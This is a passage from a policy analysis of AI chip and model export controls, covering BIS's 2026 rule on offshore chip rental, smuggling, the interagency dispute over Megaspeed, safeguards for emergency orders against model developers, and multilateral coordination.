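| A model the size of DeepSeek V3 (37 billion active parameters, 15 trillion tokens) | 3.3 × 10^24 | About 4 months |
| The largest training runs for released Chinese models, as of October 2026 | 2 × 10^25 | About 2 years |
| A model at the 10^26 threshold in American and Chinese model rules | 10^26 | More than 10 years |

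No company would spend ten years training a model, and finishing in 90 days would take about 32,000 H100s, more than 40 times the threshold. The rule therefore covers far more than frontier training. It counts capacity regardless of how customers use it, so it also applies to companies that fine-tune models, run experiments or answer users' questions. The memory of 758 H100s could hold about 20 copies of Kimi K3. Renting them at an assumed $2 per chip per hour costs about $13 million a year, which many medium-sized companies can afford.

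WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, since the Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much without a licence as a low-volume order. But there are reasons to set it low. A Chinese company can't normally buy even one of these chips without a licence, so letting it rent 758 is generous by comparison. The third row of calculations would also change for a developer that distils or fine-tunes an existing model. This takes much less computation than training one from scratch, so a threshold of 32,000 chips would miss all of that work.

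The disadvantage is that BIS will have to review many applications from companies that pose little risk. It could reduce the work by requiring registration above 12,000,000 TPP and a licence only above 120,000,000 TPP, or about 7,600 H100s. That many chips could reach 10^26 operations in just over a year, so the licence requirement would still catch a serious attempt at a frontier model. These thresholds would be too lenient if the aim is also to keep Chinese companies from offering AI services from data centres abroad.

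### Knowing the customer's customer

A chip often passes through several companies before anyone uses it. An American designer might sell chips to a Taiwanese server maker, which sells servers to a data centre in Japan. The data centre then rents them to a start-up in Singapore, which trains a model for a Chinese carmaker that the designer has never heard of.

BIS expects exporters to get information from the data centre about how it checks its customers, including for direct or indirect ownership or control by companies in restricted countries. Holland & Knight and WilmerHale write that if the data centre won't answer, BIS will presume the exporter knows of a forbidden use, while National Law Review describes a "red flag" that the exporter has to resolve before shipping. Under either account, a sensible exporter will wait for an answer before it ships.

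The rule's preamble also extends the control to customers with no Chinese owners if they train or help train models for a company in a restricted country, or provide models to it. The control would probably cover the Singapore start-up in the example because of the carmaker. The table applies the rule to some invented cases and includes BIS's reading of its 2023 rule.

| Case | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
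| A Norwegian data centre rents 1,000 of its 10,000 H100s to a Chinese company | Yes, since 1,000 chips exceed the threshold |
| A Norwegian data centre with 400 H100s rents 300 to a Chinese company | Not under the new threshold, but BIS says its 2023 rule covers a customer using more than half of a data centre's capacity |
| A Singapore start-up without Chinese owners rents 1,000 H100s in Norway to train a model for a Chinese carmaker | Probably, according to the preamble |
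| A Chinese retailer rents 1,000 H100s in Norway only to recommend products | No, if the exporter files the report |

It's unclear whether publishing a model's weights counts as "providing" the model. Delivering the weights to a Chinese company clearly does, and publishing them makes them available to everyone, including Chinese companies. If publication counted, any developer renting enough covered chips abroad would need a licence to release an open model. BIS probably didn't intend this, since it has long left published software uncontrolled, but it should say so.

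BIS's most contentious claim is that its 2023 ban on exporting chips "for an entity" headquartered in China always included chips bought mainly to rent to such an entity. It tells companies that broke this rule to report themselves. National Law Review finds this surprising because the 2023 rule didn't expressly mention computing services. According to Mondaq, BIS itself had in May 2025 treated training for Chinese companies on rented chips mainly as a warning sign of weapons or military-intelligence uses, so a company could reasonably have concluded that ordinary rental was legal. A regulator that changes its reading of a rule should apply the new reading only from the day it announces it, or companies will stop trusting its guidance.

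Customer checks work better for computing power than for API accounts in one respect, because there are far fewer customers to check. A data centre may have only a few dozen customers large enough to matter, so its staff can examine company registers and ask who the final user is. Without reading a customer's data, they can also tell roughly what kind of work the customer is doing, though not for whom, from how it uses the chips. A large training run keeps thousands of chips working close to full power for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, while chips answering users' questions are usually busier by day than by night.

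The checks also create a commercial risk. A Malaysian operator has to tell an American supplier who its customers are, and that supplier may run a rival cloud service. An independent auditor could instead examine the customer list and tell the supplier only whether the operator passed.

### Smuggling and offshore rental

Import figures show signs of the trade in rented computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on China, according to National Law Review. Local demand alone can't easily explain these imports, but they don't prove that the chips went to China or served Chinese customers, since American cloud companies have also built data centres in the region.

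Smuggling is harder to measure. The network Gomes cites moved at least $160 million worth of advanced chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips, or about seven times the new rental threshold. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the previous year, with a median estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little is known. If 140,000 H100s reached China and worked together, they could perform 10^26 operations in about three weeks, although smuggled chips usually end up scattered among many buyers.

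Restricting chip rental may make smuggling worse, because Chinese developers had less reason to pay smugglers while they could rent the same chips in Malaysia. For a regulator, a rented chip is much better than a smuggled one because the operator knows who is using it and can switch it off. Licensing some rental to low-risk Chinese customers would keep part of the trade visible to officials.

Officials can look for smuggled chips by checking sales records, inspecting sites and monitoring electricity use. A data centre with 5,000 H100s needs several megawatts, which is difficult to hide from the power company. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. These disclosures would help BIS more than another American rule would, because BIS has few inspectors abroad and needs the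 host country's permission to work there.

### Do the controls help Chinese chipmakers?

The main objection to chip controls is that they give China's chipmakers a protected market. If Alibaba can't buy from Nvidia, it has to buy from Huawei. Huawei then has more money for research, and Chinese programmers have more reason to write software for its chips. The United States might slow Chinese AI for a few years and then face a competitor it can no longer influence.

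Supporters reply that China decided to build its own chip industry long before 2022, so selling it American chips wouldn't have changed that decision. The United States also controls the equipment for making advanced chips. BIS tightened those controls in December 2024 and restricted more than 140 additional companies, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* describes. If Huawei already sells every advanced chip it can make, keeping Nvidia out of China doesn't let Huawei make more next year.

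The reply is convincing in the short run, but it depends on the equipment controls holding. Over ten years, a guaranteed market probably helps Chinese chipmakers, since profits and experience accumulate and customers adapt their software. The American decision to consider H200 sales can be seen as a compromise that keeps Chinese companies partly dependent on Nvidia without giving them its best chips. In May 2025, BIS also tried to limit Huawei's market abroad by warning that using its Ascend chips "risks violating" the EAR, but the warning is hard to enforce against a company with no American business.

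Chinese developers' smaller training runs suggest a shortage of chips but don't prove that export controls caused it. The controls probably also encouraged these developers to do more with less computing power.

### Chips and models compared

| | Chips | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Can a buyer copy it? | No | Yes, if it has the weights |
| Who makes it? | A few designers and factories | A few frontier developers, and many others with less capable models |
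| What can officials count? | Shipments, servers and electricity use | API accounts and requests, but not private copies |
| When does a new restriction take effect? | After months or years, as existing chips age | Within hours for API access, never for published weights |
| What remains outside the control? | Chips already abroad and foreign substitutes | Foreign models, stolen weights and downloaded copies |

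Chip controls are useful because so few factories can make advanced chips that a regulator can monitor them, whereas it cannot monitor every programmer who might copy a model file. The November rule requires these factories, and the companies that package chips, to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless its designer has approved or authorised status or the factory or packager can show otherwise. This makes it harder for a Chinese designer to order chips through a front company.

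Model controls and chip controls can fill some of each other's gaps. Model controls can't stop a foreign company from training its own model, but a shortage of chips makes that slower and more expensive. Chip controls hardly affect a thief who runs one stolen copy of a model to plan a single attack, since a few dozen H100s are enough for that. They constrain someone who wants to run thousands of copies at once much more, for example to search for software flaws.

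Chip controls don't stop a Chinese company from using an American model through its API, because the American provider supplies the computing power. To stop that use, officials have to restrict access to the model. They also have to act against distillation through the API, since a laboratory with few chips gains the most from copying a stronger model's answers.

Model and chip controls can apply to the same transaction. If a Chinese developer rents American chips in Malaysia to run an unpublished model that exceeds China's proposed thresholds, it would need MOFCOM's permission to export the weights, and the data centre would need a BIS licence for the chips, so either government could stop the project. If American developers again needed a licence to export their weights, BIS could review the model and the data centre in one application.

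### What remains without a control on weights

Since ECCN 4E091, the list entry for unpublished model weights, disappeared in November 2026, American law has treated chips much more strictly than models. Weights now most likely fall into EAR99, the residual class that usually needs no licence. If so, an American developer would need a licence to send a single H100 chip to a private company in Beijing, but could send the same company its best closed model without one, unless the developer knew of a forbidden use, the company was on a government list, or BIS had sent the developer an is-informed letter.

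This gap matters less than it appears to, since no leading developer wants to give away weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make. But a developer short of money might sell its weights, and one that wants to keep them may still fail to store them securely abroad. The Diffusion Rule had attached security conditions to some foreign deployments of model weights. BIS can restore some of these conditions through chip licences. For example, it could license 20,000 chips for a data centre only if the operator limits outgoing traffic, logs access to the servers and lets inspectors test its security.

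The preamble's language on providing models also gives BIS some indirect control over them. If a developer rents covered chips abroad above the threshold and supplies models to Chinese companies, the data centre it uses could need a licence. A developer that does everything in the United States wouldn't trigger that requirement, even if its model were more dangerous, so control depends on where a model's chips are, which makes little sense.

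The better solution is to require a licence for the unpublished weights of the most dangerous models, as identified by capability tests, alongside the chip controls. Both should use the same definition of a restricted company, so that a cloud provider doesn't have to apply one ownership test to customers renting chips and another to customers using models. Data-centre operators should report any customer whose rented capacity could reach, say, 10^25 operations within a year. That takes about 800 H100s, so it is close to the current threshold. The model regulator would then learn of a possible training run abroad before the model was finished.

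## Who should hold these powers and what should limit them

Governments already divide these powers among several bodies. In the United States, BIS licenses exports, CAISI tests models, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify for voluntary review, and the Department of Homeland Security keeps DeepSeek off civilian agencies' computers. The Treasury runs sanctions and controls some American investment abroad, under a programme it is now revising (U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Issues Proposed Rule to Implement Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act*). China splits the powers among at least four bodies.

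### One regulator, an adviser or a split

A legislature starting from scratch could give all these powers to one AI regulator, which would test models, license their export, screen foreign models and supervise API providers. Developers would deal with one office and one definition of a covered model. But people who are good at testing models rarely know how to trace a front company in Singapore, so the regulator would have to build an investigations branch from scratch. If its head were too close to one developer, no other agency could object.

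Alternatively, an export-control agency could make the decisions and take technical advice from a testing institute, which is roughly how BIS and CAISI work. The agency already has licensing officers, investigators and contacts with foreign governments. However, it can ignore the advice or act before it arrives. The head of BIS said in July that judging the risks of models was CAISI's job, yet the government does not appear to have published any CAISI finding that supported the June order to Anthropic. Export law is also a poor basis for domestic safety duties, so another body would have to handle those.

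Splitting the powers among departments lets each handle the subjects it knows and gives officials a reason to watch each other. It also leads to conflicting definitions and long disputes.

The agency that licenses exports should not also have to promote them. Until 1975 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors, and Congress broke it up partly because critics thought it was too lenient. BIS is part of the US Commerce Department, which exists largely to help American business, and MOFCOM has a similar mission in China.

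Trade bargaining can also weaken a security agency. In September 2025 BIS adopted its Affiliates Rule, which extends export restrictions to foreign companies owned 50 per cent or more by restricted ones. It then suspended the rule for a year, and in November 2026 extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 to match the trade truce with China, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*. A government may reasonably give up some security for a trade deal, but the president or cabinet should make that choice openly, and the agency that assesses the danger should not have to pretend the danger has changed.

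The tasks need different people and different secrets:

| Task | People | Secret information |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Machine-learning engineers, professional hackers, biologists, chemists | Classified knowledge of weapons and attacks; unreleased models |
| Licensing weights | Export lawyers, security engineers | Intelligence on the recipient and its owners |
| Screening foreign models | Model testers, network analysts | Intelligence on the supplier and its government |
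| Supervising API and cloud providers | Fraud investigators, privacy lawyers | Little, apart from warnings about particular customers |
| Catching smugglers and thieves | Criminal investigators, accountants, agents abroad | Intelligence and police evidence |
| Issuing emergency orders | A few senior officials on call, with a lawyer and a tester | The evidence behind the order |

Testers are probably the hardest to hire, because AI companies pay far more than governments. The Institute for Law & AI points to a section of the Defense Production Act that lets agency heads hire people outside the normal civil service rules and pay them more, but Congress has to keep renewing the act. Few agencies could afford two good testing teams, which is a strong reason for one institute to serve every department that needs models tested.

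Investigators are scarce too. BIS has fewer than 200 special agents, about a dozen of them abroad, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), a partisan site's article that draws on reporting by The Atlantic and CBS News. Former officials estimated that up to 50 skilled employees, including semiconductor experts, had left Commerce in 18 months. Two former officials also said that three or four agents at a time, about 2 per cent of the force, were guarding Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Commerce acknowledged the assignments and cited threats against him. BIS has asked for 290 more agents, which would more than double the number. If a legislature also makes such an agency license models without giving it more staff, the agency will make decisions slowly or carelessly.

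### Commerce against the Treasury

In November 2026 a dispute inside the American government showed how divided powers can work. It concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspected of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed has said there is no evidence of illegal exports. The company had reportedly bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 130,000 chips, more than 170 times the new threshold for rented computing power.

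BIS began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and later passed the case to the Justice Department. On 13 November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that his department, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had for months favoured adding the company to an export control list. "Commerce has the pen," he said, as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chip exports*.

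Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, cite sources who said that President Trump had approved action three times. Relaying Axios's reporting, Attack of the Fanboy's *What happened in the Situation Room meeting over Nvidia chip export controls?* dates the approvals to May, August and 5 November. It reports that Lutnick warned at the last meeting that the step would start a trade war with China, and that Lutnick offered to come back with options after the president had decided. Commerce denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick. BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November, about six months after the first reported approval.

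When BIS released its rule on rented chips, it said in a press statement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce under secretary, called this distancing unprecedented and thought the quarrel sent an ambiguous signal to business, allies and China, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips*. The rule still went out in the name of Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and his staff now have to enforce it.

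Commerce already held the decisive power, which weakens the case for giving one agency all of them. Under BIS's regulations, an interagency committee can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote, so Commerce has no formal veto. But Commerce chairs the committee and publishes the resulting rule, and no deadline forces it to publish, so it could delay a listing for months. It could also act alone within hours, as it did in June when it cut off two models worldwide in an evening without an interagency review.

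The other departments were the ones pressing for action. With a single regulator, nobody else might have had the authority or the information to complain. On this evidence, dividing the powers between departments was useful, and the trouble was that they had no way to settle the dispute.

Much of the story comes from unnamed officials, and Lutnick may have had a legitimate reason for waiting. Trump suggested that he wanted to avoid an escalation with China. A minister may weigh that risk, but he should have to put the reason in writing and accept a deadline for the decision.

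A better procedure would let one agency decide after the others have had, say, 20 working days to advise. Any of them could take a disagreement to the president or cabinet. The agency would then have ten working days to publish the decision. If it missed that deadline, another named official could sign the decision instead. Officials with personal or financial ties to a company could not take part in decisions about it.

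### Safeguards, tested against June 2026

The agency in charge can misuse its powers even when the division of powers is clear. The order to Anthropic lacked most of the protections that a statute could provide.

| Safeguard | June 2026 | What a statute could require |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | None | A list of dangerous abilities and the kind of result that justifies a restriction |
| Written reasons | Two legal provisions, with no specific military use named | The evidence for the developer at once, and a public summary within days |
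| Narrow scope | All foreigners, including the developer's staff | The least restrictive measure that deals with the danger |
| Time limit | No end date | Automatic expiry unless renewed with reasons |
| Appeal | No independent and quick route | A decision by an outside panel within ten days |
| Report to the legislature | Testimony in July, after the order had ended | A confidential report within a week, and yearly public totals |
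| Protection against favouritism | One company named, with no public comparison with its rivals | The same tests for comparable models |

If officials had published criteria, Anthropic would have known before the launch which findings could lead to an order. Officials can publish a list of the abilities that concern them and still keep the test questions secret.

A 30-day limit would have improved Anthropic's position in the talks, even though it would not have shortened the order, which lasted 18 days. The company would have known the longest it could be without its customers if it refused to give way. The limit matters more for a developer that officials dislike or have forgotten about.

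American rules let companies appeal many BIS decisions, but the appeal goes to the under secretary who heads BIS. In June that would have meant asking Kessler to overrule Lutnick, his superior. An outside panel of, for example, a judge, a security official and a computer scientist would be more credible, provided all three could see the secret evidence. The order would stay in force while the panel reviewed it, so the government would lose little.

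The Center for American Progress also suggests that Congress might be able to override a restriction. This would be difficult because, under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can't cancel an executive decision just by voting to do so. It has to pass a law, which the president can veto. Automatic expiry is a stronger check. If the statute limits an order to 90 days, for example, a president who wants to keep it in place longer needs Congress to agree.

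Favouritism is the hardest abuse to prevent, since officials can usually find a security reason for helping a friend. The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples. The government could name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model before an election and leave out the Democrats. Or a president could hold back one company's model and approve one from a competitor in which his family has invested. The Center also says people had reason to question the motive for the June order, because the Defense Department has been fighting since February to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but it accepts that the order may have been legitimate. So little has been published that outsiders can't tell whether the order was vindictive, which is a good argument for safeguards.

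The most useful protection would be to require officials, within two weeks of restricting a model, to run the same tests on its main rivals, then either restrict those that perform as well or explain why not. In June, such tests would have checked Anthropic's claim that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The law could also require officials to record their contacts with developers and choose trusted partners by published criteria. These duties would take testers' time, but they would fall due after the emergency order, so they wouldn't delay a response to real danger.

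### Four views of how much power to grant

People who want a statute argue that a government without one will misuse whatever powers it has. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* warns of "ad hoc legal contortions" using export controls and supply-chain designations. The Center for American Progress, which calls the present arrangement de facto licensing, doesn't object to restricting dangerous models but wants Congress to grant that power openly, with limits that apply whatever legal authority officials use. Anderljung and colleagues discussed a stronger measure, requiring a licence to deploy frontier models, as one option for enforcing safety standards. The main difficulty with a statute is that Congress is slow, so a detailed technical definition may be out of date by the time it passes.

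Officials who prefer flexible powers, such as Kessler, think the government needs tools it can use at once, because a dangerous ability may emerge suddenly, the evidence may be secret, and nobody can list in advance everything a new model might do. They can point out that Anthropic had a better safeguard within 18 days of the order, although the two sides dispute whether the company had refused to act before the order.

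Supporters of voluntary testing, including the White House in its June executive order, expect developers to share more with an adviser than with a body that can block a release. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Defense Production Act lets competitors cooperate under agreements approved by the president, with a defence against antitrust suits. Companies could use such an agreement to share warnings about dangerous abilities, or even to set a pace for larger training runs. But companies can decline to take part, and the scheme stops being voluntary if officials punish those that do.

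The remaining view is that governments should control chips and leave models alone. Officials can count chips but not copies of a file, and they can restrict chips without judging what software may say or do. American export law has been close to this approach since November, when BIS tightened the rules on chips and removed its control on weights. Graylin and Rosenwasser agree that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading, but they don't want models left alone. They argue that the United States can regulate AI better at home without stifling competition. Chip controls also barely affect someone who runs a single stolen copy of a model.

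These views conflict less than their supporters suggest. A statute can give officials discretion for the first 30 days and require evidence and review after that. Voluntary cooperation is enough for most testing if the regulator can compel a developer that refuses. Chip controls can operate alongside these measures.

### Countries that import their frontier AI

These safeguards would not help a hospital in Lyon unless American law also protected foreign customers. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI, and that all 50 top-ranked models come from these countries. After the June order, France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

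The US-based Peterson Institute for International Economics argued in July that ad hoc controls could help China. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on its analysis to argue that unexplained orders push users towards rival suppliers and punish allies along with enemies. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* makes a similar point about open weights, which no country can suddenly withdraw. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also predicts that some countries will turn to Chinese models.

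The argument is plausible, but nobody has yet shown how many customers moved because of an 18-day interruption. Chinese supply isn't safe either, because Beijing could stop its companies from publishing their next models, for example after someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. A country that had already downloaded the weights would keep them but slowly fall behind.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare this situation to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, although most of its governments were American allies. Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou, and the three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars. In 2004, while Galileo was being developed, the United States signed an agreement with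 the European Union to make GPS and Galileo work together. Allies may therefore get better terms once they have an alternative.

Frontier AI is a harder case for Europe. A satellite system is expensive to build but then works for many years, whereas the cost of a frontier training run has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. At that rate, a European government that paid for one competitive model would have to pay about twelve times as much to train another two years later.

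Most countries would therefore do better to negotiate for access. Woodward and Rogoyski propose agreements between governments, modelled on those for energy and defence supplies, with published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies. They also want developers to keep serving allied cyber-security agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and incident responders when everyone else is cut off.

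An American president could break such a promise in a crisis, so the most valuable terms are those that take effect beforehand. Ninety days' notice for ordinary users would give a bank, for example, time to move to another model. If officials feared a serious attack, they could shorten the notice but would have to keep the exemption for defenders. Importing countries may also have to make concessions for access. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in return for its place in American AI projects. Importing countries have some bargaining power, since the Dutch company ASML leads in the machines that make advanced chips and American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad.

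### What a country without a frontier developer can do

Such a country can use many of these powers, because they apply to the user, the seller or the data centre.

| Power | Can it use this? |
|---|---|
| Procurement, market access and data protection rules | Yes |
| Testing | Yes for released models; for unreleased ones only if the developer agrees |
| Customer checks by local cloud companies and resellers | Yes |
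| Inspection of chips in local data centres | Yes, and foreign governments need its help |
| Notice of training runs | Yes, if a foreign company trains in its data centres |
| Export licences for weights | Only for copies and modified models held there |
| Cutting off foreign users of a frontier API | No |

It can also prepare to lose access. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that important organisations have at least two independent suppliers, keep a downloaded open-weight model, and regularly practise switching to it. They estimate that national infrastructure for running such models would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and a testing institute tens of millions a year. Organisations also need hardware to run a downloaded model. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerator chips for Kimi K3, which would cost about $2 million at $30,000 each, before electricity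 and staff.

Small countries can save money by sharing a testing institute or a computing centre. A country with only 20 officials to regulate AI should probably put them all in one regulator, because splitting them among four departments would leave each with too few people to do the work well.

Almost none of them can train a frontier model. Even Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws only about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

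### Why one country's controls leak

If the United States refuses to license the export of a model's weights to a buyer in Dubai, the buyer can get a comparable model from a developer in another country, and the American developer loses the sale. Chips have fewer foreign substitutes, and restricted buyers get them mainly through resale and rental in third countries.

The United States has tried to deal with this by extending its own rules abroad. In its November rule, BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that BIS may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower export status for the country. Such threats can work while everyone wants American chips, but they also hurt partners. Holland & Knight notes that Israel-based designers of advanced chips can't qualify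 for "authorized" status under the rule, so those without separate approval face immediate disruption. The threats are weaker for models, since a country can download a Chinese model instead.

Export controls work better when supplier countries agree on them, but agreement is slower. During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their controls through COCOM, in which any member could block another's export of a listed item to the Soviet bloc. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, dates from 1996, and its 42 members keep common lists of weapons and dual-use items.

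Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement could add a definition of controlled model weights to their shared list, so that exporters in Japan and Germany would face the same technical test. Members also tell each other about licences they have refused. For the more sensitive items, they are expected to report when they approve a sale that another member has refused.

But each member decides for itself whether to grant an export licence, and every change to the lists needs consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block any new entry. China, which publishes many of the best open models, is not a member, so an entry wouldn't bind it. The arrangement also generally exempts software in the public domain, which probably includes published weights.

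The Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls has had trouble defining software before. In 2013 its members agreed to control "intrusion software", meaning programs that break into computers. Security researchers objected that the wording covered their ordinary work, and members narrowed it in 2017. The United States did not put its version into force until 2022. A definition of a frontier model would be out of date after a nine-year delay.

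Smaller groups of countries can move faster than Wassenaar. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands introduced controls on chipmaking equipment after talks with the United States. In 2024 several governments adopted similar controls on quantum computers and other items without waiting for Wassenaar. BIS let exporters send many of these items without a licence to countries with equivalent rules.

A group of countries with frontier developers or large data centres could do the same for models. Its members could agree to:

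- use the same tests for dangerous abilities, and accept each other's results;
- consult before approving an export of weights that another member has refused;
- warn each other within 24 hours of a suspected theft;
- give notice before cutting off each other's users, and exempt their cyber defenders.

Each of these arrangements gives members something in return for their restraint. An ally that adopts the export rules would get more reliable access to American models, a benefit that threats from the US Bureau of Industry and Security cannot provide. Countries outside the group may see it as exclusive and turn to China, so it should admit any government that can meet its security standards.

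Without China, the group still couldn't stop Chinese laboratories from publishing capable weights, which is the largest gap in its controls. Agreement with Beijing on commercial competition is unlikely, but neither government gains if a criminal can use a free model to make a pathogen. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* describes a planned dialogue between the two governments as a way out of the escalation. They could start by promising to test their own developers' models for help with biological weapons before anyone publishes the weights. Each could later check the other's work by downloading the model and repeating the tests, but by then neither could recall a model that failed.
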